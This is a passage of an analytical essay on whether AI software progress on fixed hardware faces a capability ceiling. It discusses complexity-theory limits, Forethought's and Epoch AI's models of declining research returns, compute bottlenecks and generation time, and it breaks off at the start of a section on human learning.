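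By contrast, a limit that many researchers had assumed for another task, 3-SAT, turned out not to exist. 3-SAT is a logic problem with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each involving three variables. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Better algorithms might make c smaller, but the exponent would always grow in proportion to n.

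OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch, gives the new running time. Leaving out a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The O means "up to a constant factor". The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no constant c can satisfy the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Its algorithm also counts how many settings meet the conditions. Both companies wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

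The hypothesis had seemed safe mainly because nobody had found a faster algorithm. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow explained that his field lacked the tools to prove strong minimum running times, so it relied on assumptions, including a stronger version of the hypothesis. He could not be sure that the assumptions were true, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Gasarch made a similar case for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In a note from about 2024, which he described as dated when he published it in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he based his belief that no algorithm could be substantially faster than the known one on his own opinion and on the fact that many people had tried to find one.

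Many other supposed limits depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or its stronger version, such as the time needed to find a clique, a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. Computational Complexity points out that those limits have lost their support but may still be real. The new algorithm also does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

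Other assumptions have become firmer. The unique games conjecture, which Fortnow also listed in 2016, implies limits on how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a proof of the conjecture among the results OpenAI released in October. The post also reports that AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, so the recent results are no reason to expect every assumed limit to be disproved.

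### The case of matrix multiplication

The ordinary method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns performs n^3 multiplications, and researchers have spent decades looking for methods with a lower exponent. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to about 2.371 in August 2026 and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that any method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Gasarch writes that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. Many researchers had expected the exponent to fall to 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that an exponent of 2 would have let computers multiply matrices almost as fast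 as they can write down the entries.

For the matrices in the table above, the ordinary method takes 4,096^3, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The proved minimum is about 67 million, 1,024 times fewer. The best program in the table is within a factor of 2.4 of the chip's speed limit but may use up to about 1,000 times as many multiplications as necessary. Nobody knows how much of that gap a practical program could close, since the new method may be faster only for matrices far larger than anyone uses. Like the proof about sorting, the proof of this minimum leaves out some methods, in this case those that work on individual bits, as a computer's circuits do.

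The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that removing a theoretical limit can leave existing computers no more capable. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the most refined version of OpenAI's algorithm does nothing but try every setting of the variables unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the problem). The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

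Results of this kind describe how running time grows as problems get arbitrarily large, but fixed hardware handles only problems up to a certain size. Even if an exponent is proved to be the lowest possible, a much faster algorithm may still exist for problems of practical size. An algorithm that beats a conjectured limit may also be no faster at those sizes. These results concern exactly defined tasks, and no one has established a comparable minimum for diagnosing an illness or doing AI research.

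### Knowledge from outside the machine

The size of an AI system's own memory limits what it can do less when the system can also search the internet, ask people questions and learn from experiments. If the pocket calculator could look up the 100,000 medical answers in an outside table, a very short program would get all of them right.

The counting argument still holds when the machine can use outside resources, because the test can include them. The machine can run only finitely many programs, and one of them makes the best use of whatever is available. This is true even if outside storage is unlimited, since a program can read and write only a finite amount before time runs out. A connection of a billion bits per second, for example, delivers about 11 terabytes a day.

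However, outside knowledge can raise the ceiling, and the ceiling can keep rising as other people publish discoveries. Processing power then becomes the main constraint. Hutter (2012) suggests in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that even if an agent had instant access to all information, limited computing power would restrict how much of it the agent could use, or even search. If the system hires people or rents other computers to think for it, the hardware is no longer fixed in any useful sense.

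The objection is weaker for AI research than for medicine or chemistry. AI researchers get much of their new knowledge from experiments on their own computers, so fixed hardware also limits how much they can learn this way.

### Whether capability has an upper end

Another objection is that capability may have no natural maximum, or no natural unit for measuring one. Unlike an exam score, the number of useful discoveries a system could make has no upper limit.

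Hutter discusses a measure of intelligence that has a maximum. It scores agents between zero and one on how well they achieve goals, averaged over all the environments they might face, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, has the highest score. Hutter compares this with games. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play is easy to learn, and nothing can be more intelligent than a perfect player. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it by searching every possible game would take an infeasible amount of computation, so programs can only approach it.

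Rescaling can make a bounded score look unbounded. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), a score of 0.9 becomes 10 and 0.99 becomes 100, and the value goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, since a gain of 0.001 near the top is still tiny. But he adds that in a competition between nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide the outcome.

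Capability on fixed hardware has a ceiling even if the test has no maximum score. If the test counts discoveries, for example, one of the finitely many programs still makes the most within the time limit. Changing the scale changes the programs' scores but not their order.

The distance to the ceiling depends on the unit used to measure it. Effective compute measures better software by how much more hardware the old software would need to match it. Hutter notes that many learning algorithms stop improving at some point, however much computation they get. If the old software is one of these, no amount of hardware would let it match the best program, so the distance in effective compute would be infinite even though the best program's score is finite. An estimate of the ceiling in OOMs therefore assumes that the old software would keep improving with more hardware, at least over the range being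 estimated.

Hutter goes further and considers an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms. He is right that intelligence would stay bounded, but the bound may be high enough to allow an explosion before intelligence reaches it. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the top of the intelligence scale but cannot rule it out.

His article was a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 had listed limits in "intelligence space" as a possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers accepted that physics and the principles of computation may impose such limits, but he saw little reason to think that human thought is near them, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the maximum. This is a good reason to doubt that humans are the most intelligent beings possible. It is weaker evidence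 about how intelligent a system a particular data centre could run, because the best possible intelligence might need more or different hardware.

The counting argument shows that all hardware has a ceiling, from a pocket calculator to the largest data centre, but it doesn't determine how high that ceiling is. The limits with known values don't determine it either, since better use of chips and shorter numbers account for at most one or two orders of magnitude, and nobody has proved how few operations it takes to learn a subject or do research. The human brain does both, so it offers a place to start measuring.

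## How returns fall as software nears the ceiling

Returns to software research are zero at the ceiling, but that doesn't determine how they change before software gets there. Suppose software can double 88 more times and r is 1.2. If r stayed constant, 73 doublings of cumulative research effort would take software to the ceiling, where returns would drop to zero at once. The counting argument allows this, but it also allows returns to collapse after the first few doublings. Anyone modeling a software explosion with a ceiling therefore has to choose a path for r, and that choice can matter as much as the distance to the ceiling.

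### A steady decline

Forethought chose a simple path, in which r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling.

The rest of its model extends the equation behind r by splitting research input into AI labour and experiment compute. The exponent on labour, α, is 0.5. Experiment compute stays fixed, while labour grows in proportion to software. Two numbers describe the loop. The first, p, equals λ × α, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so suddenly doubling the number of AI researchers would make progress 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as fast. The second, r, now equals p/β.

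Two update rules generate the whole path of software:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

next r = current r − r₀/D

Here r₀ is the value of r when AI takes over the research, and D is the number of doublings between that point and the ceiling.

With r₀ at 1.2 and D at 88, the second doubling takes 3.4% less time than the first. But r has also fallen from 1.2 to 1.186, so the next gain in speed is slightly smaller. Near the ceiling, r is close to zero and 1/r is very large, so the last few doublings take an extremely long time.

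If returns decline steadily, each doubling of cumulative research effort closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. In this example, closing the first half of the gap takes about 51 doublings, and closing half of what remains takes another 51.

Forethought expects some decline because returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software, and software may come to resemble the average field. This supports a fall in r over time, but it doesn't show that the fall would be linear. Forethought says its rule "could easily be very wrong in either direction".

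### Counting the doublings

D needs care because Forethought measures the distance to the ceiling in years. It estimates from comparisons with human learning that the ceiling is 6 to 16 OOMs of training efficiency above the first fully automated research system. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought treats each OOM as one year of AI progress. The middle of the range is therefore 11 years.

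Eleven OOMs are 36.5 ordinary doublings, but the model uses Forethought's smaller doublings of software, which have recently taken three months each. Forethought also assumes that software has supplied only half of AI progress. Software alone, at its recent pace, would therefore need two years, or eight doublings, to produce one year of overall progress. Eleven years of overall progress would take 88 doublings.

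Forethought's results confirm that the smaller count, 3.3 doublings per OOM, cannot be right. In some of its simulations, software produces ten years of AI progress within one year, which takes 80 doublings. At 3.3 doublings per OOM, even a ceiling 16 OOMs away would leave room for only 53.

### Where acceleration ends and how fast progress gets

Because r falls linearly, it reaches one after software has completed a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between its starting point and the ceiling. That fraction is about 17% if r₀ is 1.2, and 72% if r₀ is 3.6, the top of Forethought's range.

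The pace of progress peaks at the same point. Adding up the gains in speed until r reaches one gives

peak pace ÷ starting pace ≈ 2^(p × D × (1 − 1/r₀ − ln(r₀)/r₀))

The following table applies this formula with p = 0.3 and D = 88. The results are new calculations from Forethought's rule, not figures from its paper.

| r at full automation | Distance covered when r reaches 1 | Peak pace, relative to the start | Distance covered when pace falls back to its starting level |
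|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.3 times | 31% |
| 2.4 | 58% | 55 times | 88% |
| 3.6 | 72% | 800 times | 97% |

With the median r, progress hardly accelerates. The expression in brackets is only 0.015, because r starts so close to one that even a slow decline soon takes it below one. Tripling r₀ makes the expression 25 times as large, and because it is in an exponent, the peak rises from 1.3 to 800.

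The exponent also includes the number of doublings, D. If D were 36.5, the peak would be only 12% above the start for an r₀ of 1.2, and 16 times the start for an r₀ of 3.6. So a modest disagreement about what counts as a doubling can change the peak by a factor of 50, even when everyone agrees on how many OOMs remain.

The largest peaks are hard to take literally. In Forethought's median case, software starts out doubling about every 11 days. At 800 times that pace, it would double every 20 minutes. Nobody could train and test a new model in that time unless training had become thousands of times faster.

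Forethought examines this problem in a variant of its model, in which developers must halve the length of their training runs whenever the pace of progress doubles. Each halving uses up one doubling of software. With an r₀ of 3.6, this lowers the peak from about 800 times the starting pace to about 300 times, again by new calculation. The slowdown afterwards is also gentler, because developers can let training runs get longer again.

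### Low returns with fast progress

Progress can remain fast for some time after r falls below one, because the pace also depends on the amount of research being done, which full automation would greatly increase.

Forethought defines full automation as the ability to replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster researchers do not get in each other's way as extra ones do. Together, these make software progress 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers gave Forethought estimates of 10 to 28 times. Forethought chose a more cautious median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

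The median case has an eightfold speed-up, an r₀ of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 years away. In a new calculation for this case, r falls below one in the fifth month. But the pace stays above its starting level until about the ninth month, and software produces roughly 4.4 years of AI progress in the first year. By the end of that year, r is about 0.7. The second year still brings 1.4 years of progress, more than the recent trend from hardware and software combined, and the third brings about half a year.

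An r₀ of 0.6 rules out acceleration from the beginning, but still gives about a year and a half of progress in the first year. Seeing AI improve much faster after full automation would therefore not show that r was above one. The test is whether successive doublings are getting shorter, and a brief record might not be enough to tell.

### Other paths to the same ceiling

Forethought describes two ways its straight line could be wrong. Returns might fall much faster while software is still far from the ceiling, because many orders of magnitude of improvement require huge experiments that fixed hardware cannot run. Or returns might stay near their current value until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling.

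Logistic growth resembles the second possibility. It follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly exponential at first and then levels off as it approaches a maximum. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use an S-curve to explain how acceleration ends. They point to the human population, whose doubling time fell from 1,100 years at the start of the common era to 40 years by 2000, and argue that accelerating growth is always one part of such a curve.

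S-shaped curves can bend at different points. In the standard logistic equation, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the maximum already reached, so almost all the slowing happens in the last OOM before the ceiling. Software one OOM below its ceiling has reached 10% of the maximum and still grows at 90% of its unrestricted rate. Two OOMs below, it grows at 99% of that rate.

Epoch AI takes a middle course in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the world economy. It has a maximum for software efficiency, S_max, but software does not run into it at full speed. The model first works out how fast software would grow without a limit, then multiplies that rate by the share of the distance still left:

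(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

S is the current efficiency and S₀ is the efficiency at the start of the simulation. If the maximum is four OOMs above S₀, efficiency grows at 75% of its unrestricted rate after the first OOM of gains, 50% after the second and 25% after the third.

The slowdown in *GATE* resembles a steady decline in r, but it is weaker. In *GATE*, being halfway to the ceiling halves the current growth rate. In Forethought's model, each fall in r changes how much longer or shorter the next doubling is, and those changes compound. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 88 doublings above the starting point, progress at the halfway mark would be about a quarter of its starting pace under Forethought's rule. Under *GATE*'s rule, with r fixed at 1.2, it would be 2.3 times its starting pace.

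The next table compares the paths, again using new calculations. In every row, r starts at 1.2, p is 0.3, the ceiling is 88 doublings away and full automation brings an eightfold speed-up. The GATE row uses only that model's brake, because in the full model software research depends on money rather than on AI labour on fixed hardware.

| How returns fall | Peak pace, relative to the start | Distance covered at the peak | AI progress in the first year |
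|---|---|---|---|
| r halves within the first OOM, then declines slowly | 1.05 times | 3% | 2.1 years |
| Steady decline (Forethought) | 1.3 times | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Constant r with GATE's brake | 2.5 times | 67% | 6.4 years |
| Constant r until the last OOM | 16 times | 91% | over 10 years |
| Constant r with a logistic brake | 17 times | 95% | over 10 years |

First-year progress varies about fivefold between the rows, even though they all have the same ceiling and starting returns. We cannot tell from past growth data which row is right. In the two most dramatic cases, an observer would see no sign of the ceiling until software had almost reached it.

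GATE's assumed distance to the ceiling also differs from Forethought's. GATE's parameter table lists a default maximum software efficiency of 10^4 times the early 2025 level, though the accompanying text gives 10^5. Users can choose any multiple from 50 to 10^8. Epoch AI calls the parameter "highly speculative" and intends it to cover only the current approach to deep learning.

It offers three rough arguments, which give quite different values. The first is based on the smallest network that could sort images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard test. Training such a network might take about 10^11 FLOP, whereas a leading image model took 4 × 10^21, which would leave room for about 10 OOMs. A comparison with the human brain suggests about 12. The third argument is that algorithms have improved by about 4 OOMs since 2014 and will more likely than not improve by another 4. The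 default of 10^4 matches this last argument, which is a forecast of continued progress and does not show that progress must stop there.

### What Forethought's simulations show

Because the inputs are uncertain, Forethought ran its model many times with randomly drawn values. The initial speed-up ranged from 2 to 32, r from 0.4 to 3.6, p from 0.15 to 0.6 and the distance to the ceiling from 6 to 16 years. For the first three, ranges spanning the same ratio were equally likely, so r was as likely to fall between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. For the distance, every value in the range was equally likely.

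| AI progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds these to about 60% and 20% for one year, and 40% and 10% for four months. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Most runs that fit three years of progress into one year also fit it into four months, so fast progress tends to come in a short burst. The variant with shorter training runs gives almost the same results.

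The ceiling affects the two rows of the table differently. It can slow software progress but never makes three years of progress impossible, because every draw leaves room for at least six. Ten years is impossible in the 40% of draws where the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away. About 30% of the remaining draws achieve ten years. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year would require a ceiling about 30 OOMs away, unless a new kind of AI made effective compute a poor measure of progress.

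How much a more distant ceiling adds to AI progress depends on r. The table below shows AI progress in the first year, newly calculated from Forethought's rules with p = 0.3 and an eightfold initial speed-up.

| r at full automation | Ceiling 6 years away | 11 years away | 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 3.6 | about 6 years | about 11 years | about 16 years |

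If r starts at 0.6, the ceiling hardly matters, because research gets too hard long before software comes near it. If r starts at 1.2, moving the ceiling from 6 to 16 years away increases the first year's progress by about half. If r starts at 3.6, software covers almost the entire distance to the ceiling within a year, so the ceiling alone determines how far it gets.

Forethought also ran a version with a more distant ceiling, 9 to 19 years of progress away. In that version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once, and the simulation begins before full automation, when software is further from the ceiling. The probability of three years of progress within one year barely changes, at 59%, but the probability of ten years of progress rises to 32%. The extra distance does not explain all of that increase, because Forethought also raised the median r from 1.2 to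 1.7.

r should be higher when the ceiling is farther away. Forethought lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 to account for the ceiling, assuming a limit 10 OOMs away and subtracting 0.17 for each of the three OOMs it expects software to gain by 2030. With a ceiling only 5 OOMs away, the same method would subtract twice as much and leave r at about 0.7, below the threshold before full automation had begun. With a ceiling 20 OOMs away, r would be about 1.4. The simulations draw r independently of the distance to the ceiling, so they pair high returns with nearby ceilings as readily as with distant ones. Linking the two would probably spread the results out, with more runs that stop early and more that make very large gains.

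Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. A commenter on LessWrong objected that 40 pages of growth equations and simulations still make the estimates look less crude than they are. The objection has merit because r falls in a straight line in every variant Forethought published, although the starting returns and the distance to the ceiling vary. The percentages for how often certain outcomes occur therefore leave out uncertainty about the shape of the decline, which in the median case can change the first year's progress from about two years' worth to more than ten.

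## Reasons returns may fall long before the ceiling

Returns can fall long before software reaches the ceiling because researchers have to search for better programs on the same computers that will run them. Suppose a training method would make models a million times more efficient on the existing hardware, but nobody can confirm that it works without a test run ten times larger than the hardware allows. Research may then stall even though the ceiling is at least six orders of magnitude away.

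### Gains that came with bigger computers

Past software gains came while the computation used to train notable models was rising about fourfold a year.

One study estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular innovations. They undid the improvements in a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but they overlapped, and the small modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older network design it replaced.

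The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to an early transformer. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data multiplies that gain by 3.7, a factor that also depends on scale. Including the improvements that help equally at any scale, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it, measured logarithmically. For a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, the same research gives a gain of only about 20-fold.

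After the transformer appeared in 2017, its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because developers kept buying computers. On fixed hardware, a new design would bring its gain once, and any further progress would need another new idea. This difference can be hard to see in past records. Gundlach and colleagues consider an unchanged modern transformer design trained with more computation each year. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't rise relative to a standard transformer.

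Forethought allowed for this effect by multiplying r by 9/16, or 56%, the ratio of a nine-month doubling time for efficiency, from a period of growing scale, to a 16-month doubling time at fixed scale. The figures from Gundlach and colleagues suggest a larger correction for small computers, since a 20-fold gain is only 37% of a 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying by 37% would lower r from 3 to 1.1 instead of 1.7. Subtracting 0.5 for the approach to the ceiling, as Forethought does, would then leave about 0.6 instead of 1.2.

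That would be too pessimistic for a large data centre. If its researchers found a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, they would immediately get the full gain for machines of that size. They would miss only the additional gain on larger machines, and any designs that help only at those larger sizes.

The 3,360-fold total is uncertain because it extends results from very small models to training runs of about 10^22 FLOP, so a small error in the trend would change it considerably. The earlier estimate was 6.5 times as large. Better training data, which the team did not test, may explain part of the gap.

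### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

After full automation, a developer could have thousands of times more research labour but no more experiment compute. The speedup in progress would depend on whether better planning and analysis can make up for the shortage of experiments.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the need for compute to run experiments would stop a software explosion early. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they note that AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in experiment compute of the software fields they compared. Both have been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. They add that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much research work without a dramatic acceleration. For a numerical estimate, they use the elasticity of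 substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and when it is below one, a shortage of either becomes a hard limit. At 0.7, they argue, a software-only acceleration would end within one order of magnitude.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply by Tom Davidson, restates their argument with a standard economic formula:

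Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Davidson sets α, the weight on compute, at 0.5. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how well compute and labour can replace each other, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

If K and L both start at 1, Y also starts at 1. As labour then grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero because ρ is negative, and the bracket falls towards 0.5. At ρ = −0.4, the pace approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7 times its original value. At ρ = −0.2, it approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times. The table shows the results for smaller increases in labour.

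| Increase in research labour | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 million times | 5.6 times | 24 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 5.7 times | 32 times | unlimited |

These limits on speed don't account for improvements getting harder to find. How long acceleration would last depends on how much extra labour still helps. At the start, 1% more labour raises the pace by 0.5%. At ρ = −0.4, after labour has grown tenfold, another 1% raises it by only 0.28%. Returns fall in the same proportion, so an r of 1.2 would drop to about 0.7.

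By this new calculation, r would fall to one when software had improved only 2.3-fold, which agrees with Erdil and Barnett's claim. If r started at 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, acceleration would last until software had improved about a hundredfold. At ρ = −0.2, these figures become about fivefold and 9,000-fold. None of them depends on how far away the ceiling is.

### Evidence from AI companies

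Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute can easily replace labour. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above one, so a shortage of compute would not impose a hard limit.

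Counting experiments instead of raw computation reversed the result. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the leading ones, each test has become more expensive, because the leading models grew faster than computation got cheaper. The companies kept paying for more compute, which suggests their researchers could not do without it. With experiments counted this way, the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

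Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, but the second estimate depends on how that number changed. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when compute prices were calculated a different way.

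Ho and Whitfill used a simpler method to account for fixed experiment compute in their estimates of r. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should reflect how much it contributes. They put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds, so extra labour alone should have a third of the effect of extra labour and compute together. This lowers their r from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. The method assumes ρ = 0, and a harder bottleneck would lower r further as labour grew. Forethought made a much smaller cut for fixed experiment compute, from 4 to 3.

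### Davidson's reply

Davidson argues that the manufacturing figures imply an implausibly low top speed for research. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and their median estimate was a factor of six. At ρ = −0.4, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could not speed up progress by more than that.

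He also doubts that such figures apply at this scale. The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a software explosion would increase research labour by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also don't measure the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster.

A further objection is that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same machines. If a model of a given ability needs half as much computation to train, they can run twice as many experiments with it. A critic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the leading models are informative, and that fixed hardware can run only a limited number of those. Davidson replies that progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew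 faster than the total supply of compute.

This reply works only if small experiments predict what happens in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation whose value grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Yet their own experiments showed the transformer's advantage growing with scale in models of under 30 million parameters, because they looked at the trend across several sizes. Researchers could use the same method to find some scale-dependent ideas with little computation, though they would still miss ideas that help only above a certain size. Chan and colleagues add that researchers could try approaches that need less computation, or look for improvements that need no experiments. A mathematical proof that some calculation takes fewer steps would be one example.

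*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, offers a small piece of direct evidence. In one version, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while each experiment ran, until the experiment finished or the model had produced 200,000 tokens. The extra thinking made it use compute 1.38 times as efficiently and raised the total cost by 53%. But the 95% confidence interval for the efficiency figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

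Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows by at least five OOMs within a year without more hardware. He thinks experiments probably don't limit the early stages of an explosion but could well do so after a few OOMs. Experiments may start to slow progress somewhat earlier, since in the table progress at ρ = −0.2 is only a third as fast as at ρ = 0 once labour has grown a thousandfold.

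In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of the whole loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, instead of its separate parts. They measure capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own, without more people or computers, if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%. This figure has been rising, but they warn that the loop could weaken later if data, computation or human judgement runs short.

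### The time each round takes

Each round of improvement also takes time. A developer that discovers a better training method must use it to train a new model before the method yields better AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of each round the "generation time".

The equation behind r treats improvement as continuous, so it leaves out generation time. As a result, it predicts infinitely good software by a definite date when r is above one. Ord shows that this cannot happen in a loop of separate rounds unless the rounds shorten towards zero. Each round adds only a finite amount, so reaching infinity would take infinitely many rounds.

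Those rounds must also shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of six months, three months, six weeks and so on, each half as long as the last, would all fit into one year. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on would take forever, even though they also shrink towards zero. If rounds have any minimum length, software cannot reach infinity by a definite date, however large the gain from each round.

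A minimum generation time would change how progress approaches the ceiling set by finite hardware. In his closing section, Ord describes one plausible course. At first, automation shortens each generation and progress accelerates. Once generations cannot get any shorter, software improves by a constant factor per generation, so growth becomes steadily exponential. Much later, it levels off near the ceiling. During the exponential phase, doubling times would stop shrinking, just as they would if r had fallen to one, even though most of the room for improvement remained.

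How much a minimum time per research round slows progress depends on how long that minimum is. Suppose each round doubles software efficiency, the first takes three months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one week. The first 25 rounds would take about 28 months and bring 7.5 OOMs. The next 15 would bring another 4.5 OOMs in 15 weeks. If the minimum were three months, the same 12 OOMs would take ten years.

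Ord also lists limits that could stop progress altogether. Even the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same computers. The available training data may lack the information needed for some skills, and weaknesses in the first automated researchers may stop the loop early. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a similar possibility, an "abstraction barrier" that would keep AI systems trained mainly on human work within existing human concepts.

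### Ideas that get harder to find

Another argument applies to every kind of research. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. Even a slight decline in research productivity would add up to a large one over the many rounds needed to improve AI by several orders of magnitude.

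The models described earlier already include this decline, through β, and one of Thorstad's own examples suggests that a growing workforce can sometimes overcome it. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, so keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much effort, or roughly four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, which gives an r of about five. If each of those doublings had also doubled the research workforce, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity.

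This does not settle the question for AI software, where r is much closer to one. Thorstad's argument would be stronger if β rose as the best ideas ran out, because r would then fall as software improved.

*From AGI to ASI* calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of AI researchers would have a negligible effect, and suggests that harder problems may slow progress only slightly. This supports an initial burst of progress, but a workforce of any fixed size would eventually slow down as the problems got harder.

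### Telling an obstacle from a ceiling

Suppose software improves by three orders of magnitude after full automation, and then progress slows sharply. The developer could investigate by adding hardware for research and running the resulting software on the original machines. The test needs the original machines because a bigger computer can make an AI system more capable even when its software has stopped improving.

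If software developed with the added hardware runs much better on the original machines, the ceiling was not close, and progress had slowed because the developer lacked experiments or AI researchers. If the new software does better only on larger machines, the gains depend on scale, and the original machines may be close to their own limit. If a large increase in research hardware produces no improvement on any machines, the likely explanation is a nearby ceiling or a limit of the current approach to AI that more hardware cannot remove.

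## Human learning as a yardstick

A person can become an expert in medicine or AI research in about 30 years. If the brain does this with a certain amount of computation, then some software could do it with the same amount, assuming that a computer can in principle perform any mental task a brain can. The ceiling on AI capability is therefore at least as high as human learning for any machine with enough arithmetic capacity, memory and connection speed to do the brain's work.

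### A lifetime in FLOP

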